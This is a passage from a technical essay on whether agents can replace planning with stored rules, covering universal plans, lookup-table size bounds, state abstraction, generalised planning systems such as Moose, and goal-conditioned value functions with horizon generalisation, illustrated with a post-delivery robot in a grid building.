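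Schoppers's more conciliatory reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), described universal plans as a cache, a store of ready answers that uses space to save time. Schoppers considered both extremes of this trade-off undesirable but thought more storage was worthwhile. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly hold the results of earlier planning. By then, Schoppers and Ginsberg disagreed mainly about how much to store.

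Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objected that Ginsberg's count treated sensors as independent, whereas real ones often aren't. A block that is on the table, for instance, can't also be on another block. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N situations, but universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N³. Going from 10 to 20 blocks raises the number of situations from 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁶, while the plan becomes about eight times larger. The plan grows so much more slowly because its rules use variables, so a single rule such as "if anything is on the block you need, move it to the table" covers every block.

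### Small, fast and sure to arrive

These replies show that some tasks have compact plans, but not that every task with a short description does. Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) gave strong evidence that some tasks with short descriptions have no compact plan.

In their planning problems, a situation is a list of facts, each true or false, and each action has conditions and effects. They asked whether a universal plan could meet three demands. First, it should be small, meaning that the plan and its working memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Second, it should be fast, with the same kind of limit on the time to choose each action. Third, if the goal is reachable from the current situation, following the plan should eventually reach it, though not necessarily by the shortest route.

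Jonsson and Bäckström showed that for some problems, a plan that met all three demands would also solve 3-SAT, a puzzle in logic. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a list of three-part clauses, such as "x or y or not z", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Nobody has found a method for solving it whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables.

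This becomes a planning problem if a robot's goal is to tick every box on a form. The form has one box for each clause that n variables can make. Each of a clause's three parts can be any variable or its negation, so there are (2n)³ = 8n³ boxes. All the variables start unset. The robot can set an unset variable to true or false, and it can tick a box if the settings so far make that clause true. To pose a particular formula, the experimenter ticks the boxes for all clauses not in the formula before the robot starts. The robot can then reach its goal only if the formula has a solution.

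With three variables there are 216 boxes. Suppose the formula consists of "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z", so that 214 boxes start ticked. The robot can set x to true and tick the first remaining box, then set y to false and tick the second. But if it sets all three variables to true, it can never tick the second box, because it cannot unset a variable. A plan that is sure to reach the goal must therefore give the right settings the first time, whatever the formula.

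The goal and the actions are the same for every formula with n variables, and only the starting situation differs, so one universal plan would have to handle all these formulas. If that plan were small and fast, anyone could use it to solve 3-SAT by setting up the form for a formula and following the plan. This would take at most 8n³ + 2n moves because no move can be undone. The formula has a solution exactly when the robot ends up ticking every box.

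Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if a small aid for each size of formula made 3-SAT quick to solve, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of problems, each apparently harder than the one before, and a collapse would mean that the classes above the second level are no harder than those at it. Most complexity theorists believe the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, doesn't affect this result, because the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps (Aaronson, 2026), which still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

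The result is stronger than Ginsberg's because it doesn't rely on arbitrary plans. The form-filling task has a short, regular description, and each action has at most two conditions. The result also applies to any mechanism, including rules with variables like Schoppers's, however long someone spends preparing the plan. An earlier theorem by Selman had ruled out small, fast plans that always take the shortest route, even for some goals in the blocks world. Jonsson and Bäckström showed that in some families of problems, small, fast plans can't be relied on to reach the goal at all.

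The theorem is a worst-case result. A small, fast plan must fail from some starting situations where success was possible, but it could still succeed from most.

### Paying in memory or in time

If a plan can be either large or slow, the difficulty disappears. Jonsson and Bäckström described both solutions.

To build the large table, someone works out a shortest route to the goal from every situation and stores its first move. The robot can find the right entry by checking one fact after another, since each answer narrows the possibilities. With 30 true-or-false facts, the table has about a billion entries, and the robot finds the right one in 30 checks.

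The slow program is a planner. In each situation it searches for a shortest route, reports only the first move, and discards the rest. After the move it searches again. Judged only by its moves, it is a universal plan. The program stays the same size however large the problem is, and it needs little working memory if it tries routes step by step instead of storing them, but the search can take exponentially long.

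The planner has to look for shortest routes because a robot that replans after every move may never arrive if its routes are longer than necessary. Suppose the post robot is in room 13 with a letter for room 25, and its planner finds a roundabout route that starts by going west to room 12. From room 12, the planner finds a route that starts by going east to room 13. Both routes end at room 25, but the robot makes only the first move of each before replanning, so it goes back and forth between the two rooms forever.

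The theorem therefore limits planners as much as tables, so no small planner can solve every form-filling problem quickly. A table has to be large only for problems that a small mechanism would take a long time to solve. Where shortest routes are easy to find, a small, fast plan exists. For example, the post robot can reach room 25 by following "go south until you reach the wall, then east" instead of the 25-line table.

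As before, only the table has to be computed again when the goal changes.

Some problems can also be solved by choosing moves at random, with no map or table. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, considered problems in which every move can be undone. In these problems, a robot that keeps moving at random will eventually reach any reachable goal, and on average it needs no more moves than the number of situations multiplied by the number of connections between them. The building has 25 rooms and 40 connections, so the average is at most 1,000 moves, while a planner needs four to get from room 13 to room 25. Each move is quick to choose, but with 30 facts there can be a billion situations, and the walk could take longer than any robot would last. The method also doesn't help with the form, because the robot can't unset a variable.

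### How many correct answers rule out a table?

A lookup table can reproduce any record of an agent's behaviour, but it needs enough space to store the entries. In *Ruling out lookup tables*, Alfred Harwood uses the length of an agent's program to derive how many correct answers would be too many for a table of that length.

Suppose a program has given the correct output for N different inputs. If it is a lookup table, it must contain N inputs and N outputs, so m = 2N entries in total. Harwood allows the table to abbreviate each entry with a code word, as long as it is always clear where one code word ends and the next begins. If a particular entry occurs nᵢ times and its code word is lᵢ bits long, the table's length is

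L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ,

where the sum runs over the different entries. To keep this small, frequent entries should have short code words, but there are only so many short ones to go round. The limit, known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality, is

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

A one-bit code word uses up half of this allowance, a two-bit word a quarter, and so on. The shortest possible table uses all of it. In that table, no code word can give up some of its share to another and make the total shorter, which is the case when each share 2^(−lᵢ) is proportional to how often the entry occurs. The shares add up to 1 and the occurrences to m, so each share must be nᵢ/m. This gives lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), and the table's length is at least

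L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ).

If all the entries are different, every nᵢ is 1, and the bound becomes m log₂ m, or 2N log₂ 2N.

For 501 input-output pairs with no repeated entries, the smallest table takes about 9,989 bits, which would just fit in a program 10,000 bits long (a little over a kilobyte). For 502 pairs it takes about 10,011 bits, so 502 correct answers are enough to show that the program isn't a table. Harwood's own example is a program of a million bits, for which about 31,500 pairs are enough. The real threshold is lower in both cases, because the bound leaves out the instructions for searching the table and decoding its entries.

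A policy usually has only a few actions, so its outputs repeat and their code words can be shorter. If a robot chooses each of four moves equally often, ruling out a 10,000-bit table takes 740 situations instead of 502.

The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs. A list of moves for rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't have to store the room numbers, because each move's position in the list shows which room it is for. At two bits per move, 10,000 bits hold 5,000 moves, so ruling out such a list would take 5,001 correct moves.

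Readers of Harwood's post raised a related objection, that a program can do some computing before it looks anything up. To square the last digit of a whole number, for example, a program can isolate the digit and then look it up in a table of ten squares. Harwood agrees that the bound excludes only programs that are nothing but a table, and counts this one as computing the function because its length is fixed and it is right for every input. Passing that test doesn't show how a program avoids storing every pair. The rule "South until the wall, then east" would pass in a large enough building, and it involves no predictions.

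### Worlds that keep growing

Harwood's test requires knowing the program's length. Winter Cross, a fellow at the agent-theory group Dovetail, asked what success alone would show if an agent kept succeeding in larger and larger worlds. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* presents the result of this work, which was a step towards the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

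In Cross's set-up, each world contains the previous one and adds new situations and goals. A policy's score in a world is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of starting situation and goal. Cross then looks at how quickly the score grows as the worlds get larger. A lookup table has a finite number of lines, plus a default action for everything it doesn't list.

The proof also works for a series of separate worlds, which are easier to picture. Suppose the post robot works in L-shaped corridors. Corridor 1 runs one room east and then one room north, corridor 2 runs two rooms east and then two north, and so on. The letter is always for the room at the far end, so a robot that only goes east or only goes north never delivers it.

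If the robot has a table with 1,000 lines and goes north by default, it needs lines only for the moves east, which take one line for corridor 1, two for corridor 2, and so on. The first 44 corridors take 990 lines, which leaves too few for the 45th. For that corridor and all later ones, the robot always goes north and fails, so its score stays at 44 however many more there are. A robot that goes east until it reaches the corner and then north delivers every letter.

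Cross's proof is a general version of this. The lines of a finite table can cover only a finite number of combinations of start and goal. In every other case, the policy takes its default action at every step. Its total score is therefore at most a constant plus the default's score, so in the long run it grows no faster than the default's. This counts against finite tables only if the default does badly. If every corridor ran straight east, always going east would be perfect. The comparison is also coarse, because a policy that always scores twice as much as the default still counts as having the same rate of growth.

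Now suppose a policy's score does grow faster than that of every default action. Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads a description of the goal and everything that has happened so far, one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it from one state to another, and its final state determines the action.

This policy can't be a lookup table, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. (If only one action were, a table could list all the exceptions, with that action as the default.) Infinitely many inputs must include some with more symbols than the machine has states. To read one of those, the machine has to return to a state it has already been in, and so go round a loop. This is true for both actions, so the machine must contain at least two loops that lead to different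 actions. The two can overlap. A machine that alternates between an "east" state and a "north" state has a single ring, which Cross counts as two loops because the machine can stop at either state.

The corridor robot has the simplest kind of loop, in which a state leads back to itself. The robot stays in its "east" state while its input describes an ordinary room, switches to its "north" state when the input describes the corner, and remains in that state. Because each state can repeat, a machine of fixed size can handle corridors of any length.

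The policy is far from a planner, as Cross acknowledges. The loops show that it treats many different inputs alike, which a list of separate cases can't do, but not that it predicts anything or compares outcomes with a goal. The result also doesn't cover any single finite world, where a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score. If the letters suddenly had to go to the corner rooms, the robot in the L-shaped corridors would still turn north and carry them past.

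## How far does abstracting situations carry stored rules?

The robot in the L-shaped corridors could deliver every letter with two rules because it ignored how far along the corridor it was. Ignoring differences between situations in this way is called state abstraction. An abstraction is a function φ that assigns each situation s to a class φ(s), and the agent stores one action for each class instead of one for each situation. A good choice of φ can make the table much smaller, but whether the smaller table can serve a new goal depends on which differences φ leaves out.

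### When can two situations share a rule?

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of abstraction that they had defined in 2006, sorted by what each one preserves. The most permissive kind merges any situations that have the same best action. A stricter kind merges s₁ and s₂ only if every action is worth the same in both:

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a,

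where Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in s and acts as well as possible from then on.

The strictest kind is bisimulation. Under the definition in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), two situations merge only if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and is equally likely to lead to each class:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a).

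R is the reward and T is again the probability that the action leads to s′. Each sum runs over the situations in one class, and the sums must match for every class.

The two more permissive kinds of abstraction depend on the goal, because an action can be best, or be worth something, only relative to a goal. Bisimulation also depends on the goal, though less obviously. It compares where actions lead, but it tracks movement only between classes and also compares rewards, so the reward still determines which details it keeps.

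The post robot's building shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot loses one point for each move until it reaches its goal, and goes south whenever south and east are equally good. The table gives the number of classes that remain after merging.

| Goal | Same best action | Same action values | Same rewards and transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the east column | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach room 25 | 3 | 21 | 25 |
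| None (every reward is zero) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot can reach the east column by checking only whether it is already there. One rule, "go east", covers the 20 rooms outside that column. The stricter kinds of abstraction still distinguish between columns, because each column is a different number of moves from the goal, but all three kinds ignore the row.

Suppose the goal changes to "reach the north row". The stored rule still sends the robot east. Planning with the five classes doesn't help, because on that map going north from the third column leads back to the third column, just as standing still would. Room 3 is already in the north row and room 23 is four moves away from it, but both are in the same class. The robot could reach the north row by always going north, but it couldn't tell when it had arrived. If the goal were the middle row, no rule that assigns one move to each column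 would get the robot there from both the north and the south.

When the goal is room 25, bisimulation merges no rooms, so its map happens to serve every other goal too. Merging by action values loses a little information. It puts rooms 9, 13 and 17 in one class because each is four moves from room 25 and has south and east as its good directions. With no rewards, even bisimulation puts the whole building in a single class.

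Merging situations that share a best action also makes relearning harder. In Sutton and Barto's maze, the better box is on the right after either first turn: it holds 4 rather than 0 after a left turn, and 3 rather than 2 after a right turn. An abstraction based only on the best action treats these two junctions as one. A rat that already has the rule "left at the start, right at the next junction" still earns 4. But a rat couldn't learn that rule by valuing each turn according to where it leads, because left and right at the start would appear to lead to the same place. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly for a good policy may still work. The two junctions stay separate if merging also requires the best action to have the same value, and they report that this is enough for a planner to find an optimal policy.

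An agent can prepare for several tasks by keeping more detail. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of tasks, checking which features matter in each, and keeping any feature that matters in at least one. In their example, a situation consists of a grid position, a colour and a counter, the last two with d possible values each. Merging situations by their action values drops the counter, which reduces the number of situations from order d² to order d. If the sample is large enough, an optimal policy for the reduced version of a new task from the same family is also optimal for the full version. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* also develops abstractions whose guarantees cover a distribution of tasks.

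For the post robot, this protection eliminates the saving. The goal "reach the east column" requires knowing the robot's column and "reach the north row" requires knowing its row, so an abstraction that serves both must distinguish all 25 rooms.

### Describing a situation relative to the goal

An abstraction can also merge situations that have different goals. A robot in room 13 with a letter for room 15 and a robot in room 6 with a letter for room 8 both need to go east. If the robot describes its situation by where the goal lies, five rules replace the 625 entries:

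- If the goal is further east, go east.
- If the goal is further west, go west.
- If the goal is due north, go north.
- If the goal is due south, go south.
- If this is the goal room, stop.

The same five rules would work in an open grid of a million rooms. To use them, the robot compares its row and column with the goal room's, which takes two subtractions and no search.

Suppose builders put up a wall between the third and fourth columns, leaving a gap only in the south row, between rooms 23 and 24. A robot in room 13 with a letter for room 15 tries to go east, bumps into the wall, and tries again forever. It gets stuck whenever it starts in one of the four northern rows and the goal is on the other side of the wall. This happens in 240 of the 625 combinations of start and goal. The goal is east of both room 13 and room 14, but the robot should now go east only from room 14, so the description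 no longer groups together situations with the same best action.

A sixth rule, "if the way is blocked, go south", would fix this. From room 13, the robot would go down to room 23, through the gap, and up to room 15. But if the gap were in the north row instead, the rule would send the robot to the south wall and leave it there. The right detour depends on where the gap is, which the robot can't tell from the direction of the goal or the feel of the wall. In the planner's map, the wall changes eight of the 100 entries, four for each direction of travel, and the search then finds the gap wherever it is.

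### The wall-following rule

Some fixed rules can guide a robot around walls without storing where the walls are. The best known is to keep one hand on the wall. A robot that follows the wall on its right turns right if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and turns back at a dead end. It has to know which way it is facing and which neighbouring rooms are open, but its table has only four lines however large the maze is.

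The rule works in simply connected mazes, where every wall connects to the outer wall, so following any wall leads to an exit on the outside. If some walls don't connect to the outer wall, a robot that starts beside them can circle them forever.

This rule can even serve new goals. A maze of 25 rooms with exactly one route between any two of them has 24 connections, and the robot walks along each connection once in each direction before it repeats itself. It therefore visits every room within 48 moves and can deliver a letter to any of them, provided it recognises the right room when it gets there. The robot is still searching, but it does so by walking through the maze instead of using a map, and a room next door may be the last one it visits.

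In the comments on Adam Shimi's post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Rohin Shah offered the wall follower as an agent that seems "at least somewhat goal-directed" although it is hard to find a model in it. Shimi thought this depended on where the rule came from. A programmer could give the rule to an agent that had no model, but an agent that had learned the rule would presumably have worked it out from a learned model of mazes. Shah replied that he meant the hard-coded version, which still seemed somewhat goal-directed, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

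A learner doesn't need a model to find this rule, though. It could try various four-line tables in many simply connected mazes and settle on this one because it always led to the exit. Shah's judgement fits the fact that the robot still gets out if someone moves the exit or rearranges the walls. But the robot can't respond to other changes, such as a request to avoid a certain room or take the shortest route.

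### One policy for a whole domain

Researchers in classical planning search systematically for rules like this, and call the work generalised planning. A planning domain specifies the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions available, with their conditions and effects. A problem adds particular objects, a starting situation and a goal. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) describes the solution as a single policy that picks each action based on the current situation and goal, and works for every problem in a set from one domain.

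One way to build such a policy is to give each situation a number that is zero only at the goal, and always move to the neighbouring situation with the lowest number. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that if the number falls with every move, the policy is sure to reach the goal. In the open building, the robot can use the number of rows and columns between it and the goal, room 15. With the wall, this no longer works, because every open move from room 13 increases the number.

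In other domains a simple strategy is enough. In the Spanner domain, someone walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where they have to tighten loose nuts using spanners that each work only once. They can pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut, without working out in advance how many they need.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to write generalised plans for 13 standard domains. The model also had to prove that each plan solves every problem that meets certain conditions, such as the one-way path. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of the domains. Each plan is a program that takes a problem and returns a full sequence of actions. Such a program can contain a search, so the proofs alone don't show that stored rules are enough.

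Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, present a system called Moose whose plans are closer to lookup tables. It solves small training problems and extracts a list of rules from the solutions by goal regression, which works backwards from a goal g through an action a to the facts that must hold beforehand:

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

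Here add(a) is the set of facts the action makes true, and pre(a) is the set it requires. The formula removes from the goal whatever the action achieves and adds whatever it requires. The formula applies only if the action achieves part of the goal and doesn't undo any of it.

In the paper's example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to fetch a cake from the backyard. An ordinary planner finds the shortest solution, which is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, return to the kitchen and put it down. Regressing the goal through the last step shows that, before that step, the robot must be in the kitchen and holding the cake. This condition doesn't include the dog because no step depends on it. Moose replaces the cake and the kitchen with variables, which gives the rule "if you are holding an object in the place where it belongs, put it down". Going back another step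 gives "if you are holding an object that belongs elsewhere, go there and put it down". The remaining two steps give rules for an object the robot has yet to pick up, one for when the object is in the same place as the robot and one for when it is somewhere else.

Given a new problem, Moose searches for rules that match the current situation and an unachieved part of the goal. It applies the rule that achieves that part in the fewest actions, then searches again. It finds matches with a database query, so it never compares possible futures.

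Chen and colleagues tested Moose on 90 problems in each of eight domains, with 30 minutes allowed per problem. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that Moose solved an average of 719.6 of the 720 problems over five training runs. LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner, solved 558. In the Ferry domain, the training problems had at most two cars and six locations, while the test problems had up to 974 cars and 487 locations. Learning the rules took between nine seconds and nine minutes, depending on the domain.

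Moose's solutions were better than LAMA's in five domains and worse in three. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* points out that general policies can solve any blocks problem. However, they can't always do so in the fewest moves, which is in line with Selman's theorem.

The domains also suited the method. In two of them, Rovers and Transport, Chen and colleagues removed the need for vehicles to find their way through a network. Moose's rules can't follow a chain of connections of unknown length, which the post robot must do to find the gap in the wall. The researchers leave this limitation to future work.

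Moose also relies on being able to achieve one part of the goal at a time. To test how often this works, Chen and colleagues took problems from 38 competition domains and worked through each goal part by part, in random order. This produced answers to 1,184 problems within the time and memory limits, and 590 of those answers were valid. None of the 35 answers in the blocks domain was valid. If the goal there is to have A on B and B on C, for example, a robot that starts by putting A on B has to take it off again to move B.

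In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, only 2 of 50 answers were valid. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) cites Sokoban as a domain where learning a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible. An agent can instead learn to search faster there.

Even a perfect generalised plan works only in its own domain. *GADAR* (2026) aims to learn a single policy that works in domains not seen in training, by giving the policy a description of the domain along with the situation and goal. This description lists the conditions and effects of every action, so the policy receives a world model with each problem.

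### Has recognition already done the planning?

Short rules like Moose's work because their conditions pick out the right facts, and the planning may take place in choosing those facts. Ginsberg raised this objection, alongside the counting argument, to Nilsson's rules for stacking blocks to spell "fruitcake". Besides the sensor for how much of the word was in place, Nilsson had assumed one that reported which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg wrote that with such sensors it was "hardly surprising" that a universal plan was possible. His warning that sensors could do all the planning was about a robot design by Stan Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, in which the perception component could process the raw readings in any way before passing them to the action rules.

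The objection applies to abstraction in general. For any policy, we can define φ to label each situation with the action to take. The table then consists of lines such as "if the label is east, go east", and the agent has already chosen the action when it assigns the label. Some abstraction can therefore make any table trivial, but whether a useful abstraction contains a planner depends on how the agent computes its features.

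Nilsson's sensor for the block to move first can start at the block that the robot has to clear and go up the stack until it finds a block with nothing on top. In a stack of ten, this takes at most nine steps, with no predictions and no comparison of alternatives. The rules would otherwise have to do this computation, but it isn't planning. The same is true of the subtractions used to determine that "the goal is further east". A sensor that reported which box to push next in Sokoban would probably have to search, and Ginsberg's objection would be right about that sensor.

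Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem limits what such sensors can do. A small, fast sensor that computes its output from the facts of the situation, combined with small, fast rules that use that output, is itself a small, fast plan. For some families of problems, such a plan can't be relied on to reach the goal.

Planning may also have taken place before the agent acts, as it had for Shah's table player. Moose uses an optimal planner during training but not afterwards. Walsh and colleagues concede that finding an abstraction based on action values takes "admittedly daunting" amounts of time, because it requires solving the sample tasks first, but they consider this worthwhile if it makes later tasks easier.

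But useful features can arise without a planner. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* trains its policies without example solutions, by adjusting them according to how well they perform. If animals whose senses respond to the right features leave more offspring, evolution could produce a similar result over many generations without any individual comparing the consequences of different actions.

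Sometimes the surroundings supply the feature. In still air, the smell of food spreads around walls and weakens with distance. An insect that always moves towards the stronger smell can find the gap in a wall without a map, and if someone moves the food, the same rule will eventually lead it there. Similarly, the four-line player that Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated kept up with changing rewards because its situation included where the last coin had been.

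Wherever they come from, features like these serve only some new goals. The insect's rule doesn't help it find something that has no smell. Nilsson's sensor that identifies the block to move first is useful for spelling any word, but the sensor that measures how much of "fruitcake" is in place works for other words only if it takes the word as an input.

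## What changes when the goal is one of the inputs?

The post robot's 625-line table takes both the robot's room and the goal as inputs, so the robot can switch goals instantly, provided someone has filled in the lines.

Filling in one line doesn't help fill in any other. Suppose the robot learns by trial and has completed all 25 lines for room 25. When a letter arrives for room 24, it finds 25 blank lines, even though 23 of the moves would be the same as before. One trip can fill in several lines if the robot treats each room it passes through as if it had been the goal. A trip from room 13 to room 25 through rooms 18, 23 and 24 fills in ten lines, such as "from 18 to 24, go south". Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. This method still fills in only the lines the robot has acted out, so every line for a goal room it has never entered stays blank.

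The table also grows quickly when goals become more complicated. If each instruction names two rooms, "first A, then B", the table needs one entry for each combination of current room and instruction, or 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 in total. Instructions that name three rooms need 390,625 entries, while the planner's map stays at 100.

Many of the 15,625 entries are repeats, because the way to A is the same whatever B is. A robot that can split the instruction in two, and remember whether it has been to A, can use the 625-line table twice. But if the robot may visit the rooms in either order and should take the shorter trip, it also has to choose which room to visit first. From room 13, with letters for rooms 12 and 25, it should go to room 12 first. The table gives a move towards each room but doesn't record which is nearer, so the robot also needs stored distances or values.

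### Filling in untrained goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed replacing the separate entries with one learned function, V(s, g), which estimates the value of situation s to an agent whose goal is g. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches g, V(s, g) is larger the closer s is to g. A version that also takes the action as an input, Q(s, a, g), lets the agent compare actions without knowing where they lead.

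One way to train the function starts from a table with a row for each situation and a column for each goal, in which many cells are blank. The method gives each situation a short list of numbers φ(s) and each goal a list ψ(g) of the same length, and adjusts them until

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

in the cells that have values. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The same formula then gives an estimate for each blank cell.

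The post robot's building shows why this can work. Suppose it again has a wall between the third and fourth columns, with one gap between rooms 23 and 24, so every trip from west to east goes through room 23. Room 22 is three moves from room 25 and five from room 15, so room 15 is two moves further than room 25 from anywhere in the west. Given that room 13 is four moves from room 25, the robot can calculate that room 13 is six moves from room 15 without ever having made that trip. When values shrink by a constant factor with each move, these sums become products, and the value for any west-to-east trip can be calculated by multiplying one number stored for the western room by one stored for the eastern goal.

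In a grid of four connected rooms, lists of three numbers were enough to capture the outline of the values. One number seemed to separate the corners from the middle of a room, and the other two to identify the room. In another test, the function learned from the agent's own experience and generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible situation-goal pairs.

The method relies on two kinds of similarity between goals: similarity in their values and similarity in their descriptions. Rooms 15 and 25, for example, have similar values when seen from the west, but the learner can detect this only if it has some values for both. For a goal with an entirely blank column, it has only a description, such as coordinates or a picture. Schaul and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce ψ(g) from the description, so that goals with similar descriptions would get similar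 numbers.

In a small world containing deadly lava, an agent trained on a random half of the goals reached a useful standard on the other half. It did much worse when the untrained goals were all in one place. In a four-room grid, an agent trained on goals in three rooms scored 24 per cent on goals in the fourth, where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 100 per cent. Even this score required the agent to have met the fourth room's squares as situations, and the network to represent situations and goals in the same way.

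The trained function can also be a starting point for learning to reach a new goal. In one experiment, an agent that started from the trained function performed well on new goals after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for an agent that started from scratch.

However, goals with similar descriptions can be far apart. Rooms 13 and 14 have neighbouring coordinates, but the wall between them puts them five moves apart. A function that has learned to treat goals with neighbouring coordinates as close together may send the robot into the wall, just as the rules based on the goal's direction did. The number of moves between two rooms would be a better measure of similarity.

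### From short trips to long ones

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied policies based on such a measure. They asked when an agent trained only on nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Under their strict definition, a policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for every start-goal pair less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for every pair.

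They link this to a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a planner proposes a waypoint w on the way from situation s to goal g. The policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether it is aimed at the goal or at the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

For example, the post robot is in room 13 of the open building with a letter for room 25, and a planner suggests going to room 23 first. If the robot would go south whether its goal was room 23 or room 25, the suggestion makes no difference. This invariance alone doesn't make a policy good, since a robot that moves at random is also unaffected by the suggestion.

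Myers and colleagues obtain both properties from a distance d(s, g) that satisfies the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

for every s, w and g. In words, going straight to the goal is never longer than going by way of somewhere else. The distance is zero from a situation to itself and positive otherwise, but it can differ between the two directions, as it does on a one-way street. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. The policy takes the action that minimises the distance to the goal.

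The proof works by doubling the trip length. Suppose the robot already takes the best action on every trip shorter than c, wherever it starts, and is then given a goal up to twice as far away.

1. A shortest route to the goal passes through some waypoint w less than c from the start. Along that route the two parts add up exactly, so d(s, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g).
2. The distance from w to the goal doesn't depend on what the robot does now. An action that is best for reaching w is therefore also best for reaching g.
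3. The trip to w is short, so the robot already takes the best action when aimed at w. By planning invariance, it takes the same action when aimed at g.

The robot therefore handles every trip of up to 2c. By the same argument, it handles every trip of up to 4c, then 8c, and eventually every trip between any two situations.

The triangle inequality limits a network's estimates of distances that the robot never saw in training. Without it, the network could estimate two moves from room 13 to room 23 and two from room 23 to room 25, but nine from room 13 to room 25. The inequality caps the last estimate at four.

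The proof needs more than an upper limit. It also assumes that the distance to a goal equals the smallest total, over the available actions, of one move plus the distance from the next room. Suppose every distance above three moves were recorded as three. The short distances would still be right and the inequality would still hold, but all four rooms next to room 13 would seem equally far from room 25, so the robot would have no basis for choosing a move. The assumption rules this case out because one move plus the three recorded for the next room makes four, not the three recorded for room 13.

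Myers and colleagues state that the agent must already succeed on short trips everywhere, including every place it might need as a waypoint, and that their theorem covers new pairings of start and goal, but not new places. If the robot has never been in the fourth column, the theorem doesn't show that it can deliver there. Myers and colleagues also consider only goals of reaching a particular situation, and leave goals given as rewards, preferences or sentences to future work.

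### How far the policies got

The first experiment used a maze small enough to store every distance in a table. Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14 per cent of the possible pairs of start and goal ever appeared together in a walk. One policy used the average travel times from these walks as distances. For another, the researchers first corrected the distances by repeatedly applying

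d(s, g) ← min over w of [d(s, w) + d(w, g)],

which replaces a distance whenever a route through some waypoint is shorter. The corrected policy kept almost all of its success on distant goals, and giving it waypoints from a planner didn't improve it further.

They then replaced the table with neural networks and measured η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the goal is twice as far away. A network built to satisfy the triangle inequality scored about 0.8. Networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between their internal descriptions of situations and goals scored about 0.5. Apart from the random policy, policies with a higher η also tended to gain less from a planner's waypoints, as the theory predicts.

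The researchers also tested two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" in an S-shaped corridor and a humanoid. Training goals were at most 10 metres away. The table shows what share of their success rate a quasimetric network and a standard one each kept when the distance to the goal doubled.

| Change in distance | Ant, quasimetric | Ant, standard | Humanoid, quasimetric | Humanoid, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
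| 5 m to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m to 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m to 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The quasimetric network made a large difference to the ant between 15 and 30 metres but only a small one to the humanoid. Both networks lost most of their remaining success between 25 and 50 metres, so neither came close to the unlimited generalisation in the theorem.

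Myers and colleagues argue that imperfect generalisation can still go a long way. If success is certain at some short distance and each doubling keeps a fraction η, then adding up the success rates over all distances gives at least

1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …,

because each doubling adds a range of distances twice as wide as the last. The total is infinite once η reaches one half. This doesn't make distant goals reliable, though. With η at 0.8, the policy succeeds about half the time at eight times the original distance and about one time in ten at a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that η stays constant, whereas for both bodies it fell below one half at the longest distances.

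### Planning stored as distances

When it acts, this kind of policy compares the distances for the available actions and picks the action with the smallest one, without searching. We can build the distances for the post robot by hand to see whether the policy avoids planning altogether.

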